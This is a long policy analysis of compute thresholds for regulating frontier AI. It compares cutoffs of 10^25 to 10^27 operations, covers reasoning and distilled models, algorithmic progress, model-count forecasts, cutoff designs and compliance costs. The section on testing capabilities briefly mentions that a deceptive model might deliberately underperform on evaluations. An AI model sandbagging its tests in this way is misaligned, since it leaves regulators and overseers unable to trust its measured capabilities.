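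Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model less capable, but using fewer operations with the same training methods produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold also keeps small companies out of the rule. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. These estimates use a rental price they call optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

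On this view, the cutoff should be used only to select models for a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds it would notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine any restrictions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that a compute figure should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The FRONTIER Act largely follows this principle, since crossing 10^26 operations is not enough by itself to justify an emergency order.

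### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker disagrees. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker 2024), the best-known critique of these rules, concluded that the cutoffs then in force were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker wrote it while heading Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

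This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same amount as a model with 180 billion parameters trained on about 670 billion tokens. A small model can therefore outperform a larger one partly because its developer trained it for longer. Aya 23 and BLOOM also both used far fewer than 10^25 operations. They show that size is a poor guide to capability among models well below the frontier, but a frontier rule needs to identify the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute.

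Hooker is more convincing when she says that no government had justified its number. The research she reviews does not show that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that it does. They present the number as a choice about whether to watch models beyond, at or behind the current frontier. In mid-2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, so the American cutoff applied only to the next generation of models.

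A cutoff of 10^26 no longer singles out models at the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Two years of such growth would move Heim and Koessler's frontier to between 2.5 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27. The cutoff would then be behind the frontier, where they thought a rule was most likely to burden harmless models. Lawmakers who copied the 2023 figure into the bills of 2026 therefore changed the policy, because the same number now also covers models behind the frontier.

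Some of Hooker's other objections also concern harmless models. Two models with equal training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to reach the same standard in each, so a single cutoff penalises it. The separate 10^23 cutoff for biological models had the same problem almost immediately, when xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing any more dangerous than its predecessors. These are good reasons not to attach expensive duties to compute alone, but much weaker reasons to reject a cheap test.

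Her remedy is a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several performance measures. A percentile would keep the rule from covering the whole industry. But if the top 5% were covered, 200 releases would yield ten covered models and 400 would yield 20, however dangerous any of them were. A developer also could not know whether the law applied to its model without guessing what its competitors were about to release. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. It has the same weakness, since the largest run can grow without changing which models are dangerous.

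### Capability that the count leaves out

Missing a dangerous model below the cutoff is the more serious error. Heim and Koessler doubted that improvements made after pre-training would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. They published shortly before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and o1 made their position harder to defend.

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it has more time, so part of its ability depends on the compute used at run time, after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics.

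Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more run-time computing per answer than would normally be efficient can, within limits, get similar performance with about 100 times less training computing. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the same pair of figures as a possibility, and finds that none of the existing thresholds imposes a duty based on run-time computing.

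Saving on training in this way makes every answer more expensive. An answer that would otherwise cost one cent would cost between $1 and $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but it would matter little to someone who needed a few very good answers for a cyberattack. The trade between training and answering costs is therefore less important for the models that most people use than for the rare misuse that frontier rules are supposed to prevent.

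One proposed fix, from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), is to use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. With equal weights, a tenfold cut in training compute and a tenfold increase in run-time compute would leave a model's total unchanged. This sum tracks capability better than training compute alone, but it loses the main practical advantage of training compute, which is that the developer can know it in advance. Users decide how long a model runs, often months after its release.

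The shift to reasoning models has not made training compute irrelevant. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) warned that progress from larger pre-training runs might be ending and that laws built on it would no longer target the right models, but acknowledged that researchers disagreed. The fivefold yearly growth reported in 2026 suggests that developers still find large runs worth paying for. Reasoning models also depend on heavy reinforcement learning, and a threshold that counts training compute used after pre-training captures that part of the shift.

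Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", creates a different gap. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a reduction in training compute of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this or similar ways. A student trained with 10^25 operations could then match a model that took 10^26 from scratch. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that staying under the European cutoff may not help such a developer, because the AI Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other technical indicators. The FRONTIER Act's definition uses only the operation count, so the bill would not cover a company that trained only the student, although it would already cover one that had also trained the teacher.

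Fine-tuning someone else's model can cause either error, depending on whose operations count. Suppose a company releases a model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and a startup adds 2 × 10^24 to adapt it for medical questions. If the law adds the two together, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, and the startup becomes a frontier developer even though it did only 2% of the training. If the law counts only the startup's share, a much more thorough modification could escape coverage. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

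Systems built from several models are even harder to judge by training compute. Twenty different models trained with 8 × 10^24 operations each add up to 1.6 × 10^26, though each is far below the cutoff. Hooker found no guidance on whether a developer should add up their training compute. Even a rule that required this would miss a system made of many copies of one small model, since copying a model takes no further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large one.

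Heim and Koessler suggest a roughly tenfold safety buffer for improvements that regulators cannot foresee. Officials who believed that danger began at 10^26 with today's methods would set the cutoff at 10^25. This is the best technical argument for the lower figure reported for the AEGIS draft. Given the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, a tenfold buffer would roughly cover distillation but fall well short of covering run-time reasoning.

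### How a fixed cutoff drifts

Even a perfectly chosen cutoff would go out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. After two years, it takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations if *g* is 3, and about 2.8 × 10^24 if *g* is 6, which is below even the European cutoff.

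Estimates of the rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three figures between about threefold and fourfold, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found higher rates than earlier work but considered them broadly consistent with it.

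The outlier is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI. For each of several capability levels, the paper traces the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before. The slopes imply that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

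| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | Low end in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
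| 16-fold | Low end in MIRI | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | High end in MIRI | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. If that is right, the fall in compute needed to match an inefficiently trained model is mostly a one-time correction and should not be compounded over several years. It would still matter to a regulator who had set the cutoff based on that model.

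The ordinary estimates may also overstate the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as compute grows, so a developer with a small budget would gain less from them than the average rate implies, and dangerous capabilities would reach small training runs more slowly. The argument relies on extrapolation, and both changes are now old, so it is weak evidence about the methods of 2026.

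An agency could reasonably use threefold and sixfold annual rates in its main analysis and MIRI's range to test how badly the rule could fail. Even at the threefold rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of nine in two years, and the FRONTIER Act's reviews, which can only raise the cutoff, could not compensate.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if progress continues, a developer could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and that regulation through compute would probably then become infeasible. Until then, lowering the cutoff keeps such regulation workable for longer, but the burden grows with each reduction because it brings in developers with smaller budgets.

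Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a cutoff should fall. Defenders also improve, so a model that could find serious flaws in most software in 2024 may be much less dangerous once companies have used similar models to repair those flaws. Better evidence could also show that models at a certain level are harmless, which would justify a higher cutoff. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^26 operations, but they do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

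The drift also weakens part of David Sacks's complaint that a fixed cutoff will cover ordinary companies. The cutoff probably will cover many more of them, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. But a company that crosses the cutoff that year will have better methods than today's leaders, and so most likely a more capable model than the ones lawmakers had in mind. Whether that model is also dangerous will depend on how much defences have improved by then.

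### Testing what models can do

The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to measure dangerous capabilities directly. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is a much closer measure of the harm than counting training operations. A rule based on such tests could cover distilled or reasoning models that a compute threshold misses, and exempt large models that turn out to be harmless.

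But Transformer argued that without a compute filter, every new model would need expensive evaluations, which large companies could afford and many startups could not. With the numbers from the start of this section, testing all 40 models at $1 million each would cost $40 million, compared with $25 million for those above 10^25. Both options would find the four dangerous models. Testing everything would be worth the extra $15 million only if the agency thought a dangerous model might be among the 15 smallest.

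Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. A model may fail when a tester asks a question one way and succeed when the tester rephrases it, so it is very hard to prove that an ability is absent. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might deliberately make a model underperform, or a deceptive model might do so on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company does better by not looking. A compute cutoff avoids this problem because the duty to test applies before anyone knows the results.

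General capability scores would be cheaper than specialised tests. Ho and colleagues show how one might work. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and modelled each score as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test, and a regulator could in principle draw a line on that scale instead of on training compute.

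The scale is useful because it gives each model a single overall score, but that score would make a poor trigger by itself because it can hide uneven abilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that combined text and images. A model with an ordinary overall score could be exceptional at hacking. Ho and colleagues also left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a regulator using their method could not score a new model until someone had tested it on at least four.

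An early draft of SB 1047 covered models whose developers could reasonably expect them to match the performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a clause adjusts as methods improve, but it requires a developer to predict a model's performance before training it, and to defend the prediction later if the regulator disagrees. Transformer called this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge" but thought it might be necessary. It would work best as a supplement to a fixed compute threshold, so that most developers could tell from their operation count alone whether the rule covered them.

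### Covering firms instead of models

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier law should cover companies based on features of the company, such as its spending on AI, rather than features of its models. Their illustrative text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one.

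The proposal removes most of the counting problems, such as whether a crashed run counts twice or how much fine-tuning turns an old model into a new one. A covered company would report regularly on what it had found in any of its systems, whatever it called them. The law could also address dangers that are not properties of a model, such as theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee. The list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so the trigger would need fewer updates.

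Companies might try to avoid regulation by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies, and suggest that society would have to invest heavily in defending its infrastructure.

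That weakness may appear sooner than they expect. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a 10^26 run cost about 7% of the $1 billion trigger, so a company with an efficient team could train a model above the usual compute cutoff and still be exempt. The spending needed for a given capability also falls faster than the compute needed, because chips get cheaper as algorithms improve. If the compute required falls threefold a year and the price of computing halves every two years, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $56 million in two years.

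Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the two approaches, using a model-based trigger for duties that apply to the whole company. This is close to what California has done and to what the FRONTIER Act proposes. Once a company has trained a single model above the cutoff, regulators get access to its security and internal practices, including its work on models below the cutoff, but a company that has only ever trained small models is not covered.

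## How many models and developers would each cutoff cover?

Outsiders don't know exactly how many models each cutoff would cover, because developers rarely publish their training compute. The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 machine learning models. By mid-2025, it had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have.

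| Cutoff | Models publicly identified | Developers | Home countries of developers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33, plus 22 possible | 12 | US 7, China 3, France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 | At least 4 |
| 10^26 | 3, one of them doubtful | 2 | US 2 | None at release |
| 10^27 | None | None | — | — |

The list gives no totals by country or openness, so these are rough counts based on the names. The seven American developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and Inflection) made 26 of the 33 models. ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China made four between them, Mistral in France made two, and Aramco in Saudi Arabia made one. At least four of the models (Llama 3.1-405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2) have open weights, meaning outsiders can download the trained parameters.

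Two models on the list are above 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 is estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but that figure is speculative and the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4, the third model in the table, came too late for the list. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, about half of 10^27, and calls it the largest known training run.

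All these counts are probably too low by now, because the list is well over a year old and there may be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. A law also might not cover all 33 models. Three generate video, so they may not count as general-purpose, and a developer that sells only in China may have no duties in the United States.

### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, the calculation is the familiar one of six operations per parameter per token. When it publishes only its hardware, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed that the chips actually achieved, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. At 30%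 of top speed, this gives:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 operations

For most closed models, neither set of facts is public, so Epoch's researchers estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they use models whose training compute they know to draw a curve showing how scores rise with compute, then find the point on the curve that matches the closed model's score. Their final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

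To check the method, they hid the compute of several known models and estimated it from scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2 × 10^25. A regulator relying on these estimates would have wrongly placed both models above the European cutoff. The method also overestimates compute for unusually efficient developers, because their models get better scores from the same compute.

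Only nine of the 33 estimates are labeled "high-precision". Eight others, including those for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, only an argument that the model must have passed 10^25 given its performance and its developer's resources. Any of those eight models could also be above 10^26.

Epoch's counting rules also differ from those in the American laws. Epoch treats several versions built on one base model as a single model and records fine-tuning compute separately from the main total, whereas California's law and the FRONTIER Act add later training to the total. A company near the threshold could therefore exceed 10^26 under the laws even if Epoch's database lists it below that figure.

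### The forecasts, and what happened next

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would pass each cutoff by 2028. They first projected total worldwide AI compute. They took growth rates of 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year from two sources and gave the first three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective. They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for release in 2027 and 2028.

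Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of training compute, and models in the next factor of ten down used about 9%. The lower band used about a tenth as much compute as the upper band, but each of its models also needed about a tenth as much, so the two bands contained roughly equal numbers of models.

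Finally, they drew models at random until they had used up each band's share, and repeated the whole exercise 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Cutoff | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
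| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

A cutoff at one tenth of the largest training run so far covers 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, because it rises as models use more training compute.

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and its ranges contained every actual count. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest when they call it considerable. Their database includes only "notable" models, such as those that were expensive to train or widely used. Most models near the frontier qualify, but many smaller ones don't, so the medians for 10^25 are likely to be too low by 2028, when 10^25 will be far behind the frontier.

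A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected higher counts from a different starting point. It first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and then estimated how many models would cluster below it. Its median projection was ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed.

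By the end of 2025, public estimates supported only three models above 10^26, compared with the two forecasts' medians of seven and ten. Poor disclosure explains some of the gap, but neither forecast allowed for the way OpenAI trained GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the company put more reinforcement learning and other later training into a smaller model, and very likely used less compute in total than it had for GPT-4.5. The mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would put GPT-5 below the American cutoff of 10^26. But that estimate could be off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, so GPT-4.5 could have used anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, and it is uncertain whether GPT-5 fell below the cutoff.

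The reason was partly a shortage of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025, so it would have had to use around half of them for three months while also serving its customers. Josh You expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

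That constraint has eased. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so 200,000 would be about an eighth of the total. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 2.5 × 10^27 should have followed Grok 4 within a year, but none is publicly known. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, or the companies may have stopped releasing enough information for outsiders to notice them.

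### Four ways to write the cutoff

Lawmakers can fix the cutoff, raise it on a schedule, let an agency revise it, or tie it to the largest run. Comparing these designs takes an assumption about growth. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 operations in 2026 and grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate in Epoch's median scenario. It then reaches about 10^29 in 2029, since 4.6 cubed is 97. Suppose also that developers release 15 notable models a year in each factor-of-ten band below the largest run, which is roughly what Kumar and Manning found. The number of new models covered each year is then:

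15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ cutoff)

For 2028, this gives 35 new models above 10^26, compared with 34 in their forecast. The table converts models to developers using the ratio in the mid-2025 list, where 12 developers made 33 models, an average of 2.75 each. This ratio is crude, and the resulting estimate includes only developers with a new model above the cutoff that year, while the American texts cover any company that has ever trained one.

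| Design | Cutoff in 2026 | New models (developers) in 2026 | Cutoff in 2029 | New models (developers) in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 10^25 | 30 (11) | 10^25 | 60 (22) |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 10^26 | 15 (5) | 10^26 | 45 (16) |
| Fixed at 10^27 | 10^27 | 1 at most | 10^27 | 30 (11) |
| Doubles every year | 10^26 | 15 (5) | 8 × 10^26 | 31 (11) |
| Agency raises it tenfold | 10^26 | 15 (5) | 10^27 | 30 (11) |
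| One tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 15 (5) | 10^28 | 15 (5) |

A fixed cutoff is the simplest design, and developers can plan around it years ahead. A cutoff of 10^26 covers three times as many new models in 2029 as in 2026. A tenfold difference in the cutoff also matters less over time. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 doubles the number of models covered in 2026 but increases that number by only a third in 2029.

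**A scheduled increase** keeps the certainty and slows the growth in coverage. If Congress wrote 10^26 into the law for 2026 and doubled it each January, the cutoff would reach 8 × 10^26 in 2029 and cover about 31 new models. To hold coverage at 15 models, Congress would have to raise the cutoff as fast as the largest run grows and guess that rate in advance.

A cutoff that rises at a preset rate could cover few models if training compute grows more slowly than expected. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. It also expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, and longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If the compute used in the largest run grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 1.6 × 10^28 operations in 2029. A cutoff that had risen 4.6-fold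 a year would by then be almost 10^28 and would cover about three new models, while the fixed cutoff of 10^26 would cover 33.

An agency can correct such mistakes, but slowly. Suppose that, under a timetable like the FRONTIER Act's, officials begin a review in early 2028, find about 35 new models a year crossing 10^26, and publish a final rule at the end of the year that raises the cutoff to 10^27. The increase takes effect in mid-2029, after the 180-day wait. The rule covers new models at a rate of 45 a year until then and 30 a year afterwards. If officials leave the cutoff unchanged, the rate stays at 45. The European cutoff works similarly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that Article 51(3) of the AI Act permits updates but contains no formula for them.

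**A relative cutoff** needs no forecast and no rulemaking. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator looks up the largest training run at the start of each quarter, and the rule covers any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. This gives developers a definite number, but a frontier run takes about 100 days, so a company could start training under one cutoff and finish under another.

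A larger problem is that one company's training run would move the cutoff for every other company. Before Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so a cutoff at one-tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in February 2025. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have been well above the cutoff in January and below it by the spring. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which the company may not have published, so this design depends on compulsory reporting.

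The relative cutoff's steady count of 15 models isn't guaranteed either. For 2024, when Kumar and Manning set the largest new run at GPT-4o's size, the same method gives 31 models within a factor of ten of that run. When the largest run stops growing, competitors catch up and a relative cutoff covers more models.

### Raising the cutoff without being able to lower it

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act uses the agency design but lets the official only raise the thresholds, not lower them. Whether that is enough depends on which models turn out to be dangerous.

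Suppose first that many harmless models exceed the cutoff. In 2029, developers release 45 new models above 10^26, and several years of testing have shown that those below 10^27 can do little damage. The Under Secretary raises the cutoff to 10^27, which exempts 15 models a year. The bill seems to work as intended in this case, and a power to lower the cutoff would add nothing.

But the official has to decide before all the evidence is in. Suppose that, six months after the increase, someone uses a model of 5 × 10^26 operations in a serious attack. An agency that could move the cutoff both ways would start a new rule to restore 10^26. It is doubtful that the Under Secretary could do this under section 3(f), so the country might have to wait for Congress. A careful official will therefore raise the cutoff later and by less than the evidence alone would justify. Harmless models would then stay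 under the rule for longer, so the one-way power works worse than a two-way power even if the cutoff only ever needs to rise.

The other possibility is that developers train dangerous models below the cutoff. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 will take 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. By the formula above, developers will release about 21 notable models in 2029 with training compute between those two figures. Most may be harmless, but any of them could have the capability that Congress had in mind, and the Under Secretary could not cover one of them by moving the cutoff. The true number is probably much higher than 21, because Epoch warns that its counts of notable models may miss three quarters or more of all models this far behind the frontier.

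The relative cutoff does even worse in this future. At 10^28, it leaves out another 30 models that the fixed cutoff would have covered. It keeps the regulator's workload steady by ignoring every model behind the leaders, which is sensible only if the leaders' models remain the only dangerous ones. But the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

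A reasonable argument for the one-way power is that it assures a startup training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that no official can bring it under the law by lowering the cutoff. Congress could preserve much of that assurance by letting the agency lower the cutoff only to a stated floor. With a floor of 10^25, the agency could in 2029 add at most about 15 notable models a year, from five or six developers, to the 45 already covered. That extension would be modest, but it would help only temporarily, because compute needs are falling and models with the same capability would soon be below the floor too.

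## What would each change in the cutoff cost, and what would it have to prevent?

A lower cutoff covers more developers, and each must pay for reports, audits and the staff who handle them. Most published cost estimates cover only part of what a frontier AI rule would require, and two estimates for the same duty can differ more than twentyfold. To compare cutoffs, an agency needs to know which costs a developer pays once a year regardless of how many models it has, which it pays for each model, and what the public loses if a release is delayed.

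### Reports and audits

The closest official estimate comes from the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's executive order. Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and said that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds (Federal Register 2024). A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would have had to notify Commerce each quarter. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model's parameters, and the results of any safety tests. The rule would not have required the company to run those tests, so the 5,000 hours cover only paperwork.

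Commerce asked for comments on its thresholds but did not estimate what different ones would cost or convert the 5,000 hours into dollars. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, an article from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, divides the hours among 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study the article cites, each company would spend about $33,500. With five companies, each would spend about $100,000.

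Three trade groups told Commerce that the estimate was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs the crypto-payments company Pundi X, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even her lower figure would pay for about 5,700 hours of a lawyer's time at one company, more than Commerce expected for the whole industry. Wan does not run a frontier developer, and trade groups have an interest in high estimates, but the official figure doesn't deserve much confidence either. The article describes a 2018 review in which Congress's audit office examined 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and many agencies had relied on their analysts' personal judgment.

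An outside audit probably costs more than the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of audit and gives rough cost estimates for them, "with very high uncertainty". The lowest level takes several weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second takes longer and might cost $1 million or more. The top two require continuous access to the company and specialised technical checks, and could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems.

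The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would create demand for both cheap and expensive audits. A large developer's yearly audit probably costs closer to the low end. A very large developer's verifier has a harder job, and the verifier's licensed plan must include a procedure for prescribing corrections to the safeguards. Making those corrections adds to the cost of the audit.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) classifies spending of that kind as a substantive cost, which can be much larger than the administrative cost of paperwork. It reports that quality-assurance rules in nuclear power have raised the price of a plant's concrete by an estimated 23% and its steel by 41%. If an AI rule similarly raised the cost of building and protecting models, the price of an audit would not include that increase.

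A developer new to all these duties might therefore spend about $2 million a year: $1 million for a second-level audit, $700,000 for reports (about the middle of Wan's range) and an assumed $300,000 for writing and maintaining a framework. Using Commerce's hours for the reports and the cheapest audit, the total would be about $330,000 plus the cost of the framework. With a top-level audit, the total could reach $5 million.

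These amounts may fall. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work, including running evaluations, compiling reports and watching for incidents, although they think some costs will remain. If automation reduced the $2 million to $500,000, a cutoff that looked too strict in 2026 might be worth adopting a few years later.

The government also has to pay for supervision, and state fiscal analyses cover that cost. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee was analysing an earlier version of the bill, which still required audits from 2030, but it did not estimate what developers would pay for them. Most of a regulator's cost is fixed, since it needs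 lawyers and a reporting system whether it supervises two companies or 28. Supervision therefore adds to the total cost of a rule but matters much less in deciding whether to lower the cutoff further.

### Costs for each model, and the cost of delay

Other costs grow with the number of models. A developer must write a report for each release and may have to test each one. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. On a model that cost $100 million, that would be $70,000 to $1.34 million. The Future Society used this result to argue for stricter duties starting at 10^24, so it had reason to prefer a low estimate, unlike the trade groups.

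Costs per model matter because a lower cutoff also covers more models from companies already under the rule. Suppose that lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 adds two smaller models a year from each of eight such companies. The extra annual cost is $1.6 million if each model needs only a $100,000 report, or $16 million if each needs $1 million of testing.

None of these estimates includes the cost of releasing a model late. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that opportunity costs are harder to observe than compliance costs and may be larger over time, because lost growth compounds. The cost of a delay to the country is the extra value the new model would have provided in the meantime. The developer's lost revenue would be a poor measure of this. Customers who have to wait can keep using the older model or buy from a competitor, so much of that revenue is only postponed or goes to someone else.

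Suppose a new model would be worth $60 million a year more to its users and developer than the one it replaces. A one-month delay would cost $5 million, more than twice the developer's yearly compliance bill. How often delays happen depends on the duty. The FRONTIER Act's base tier has no waiting period, so a developer that prepares its report during its other launch work may lose no time at all. A verifier that finds the safeguards inadequate could hold up a release for much longer, but that delay would also be part of how the rule prevents harm.

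### What developers would do without the rule

An estimate of compliance costs can depend more on a company's existing practices than on the price of any duty. The European Commission's 2021 *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* caused a dispute about this. It estimated that making a high-risk AI application comply would cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 once and €5,000 to €8,000 a year, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

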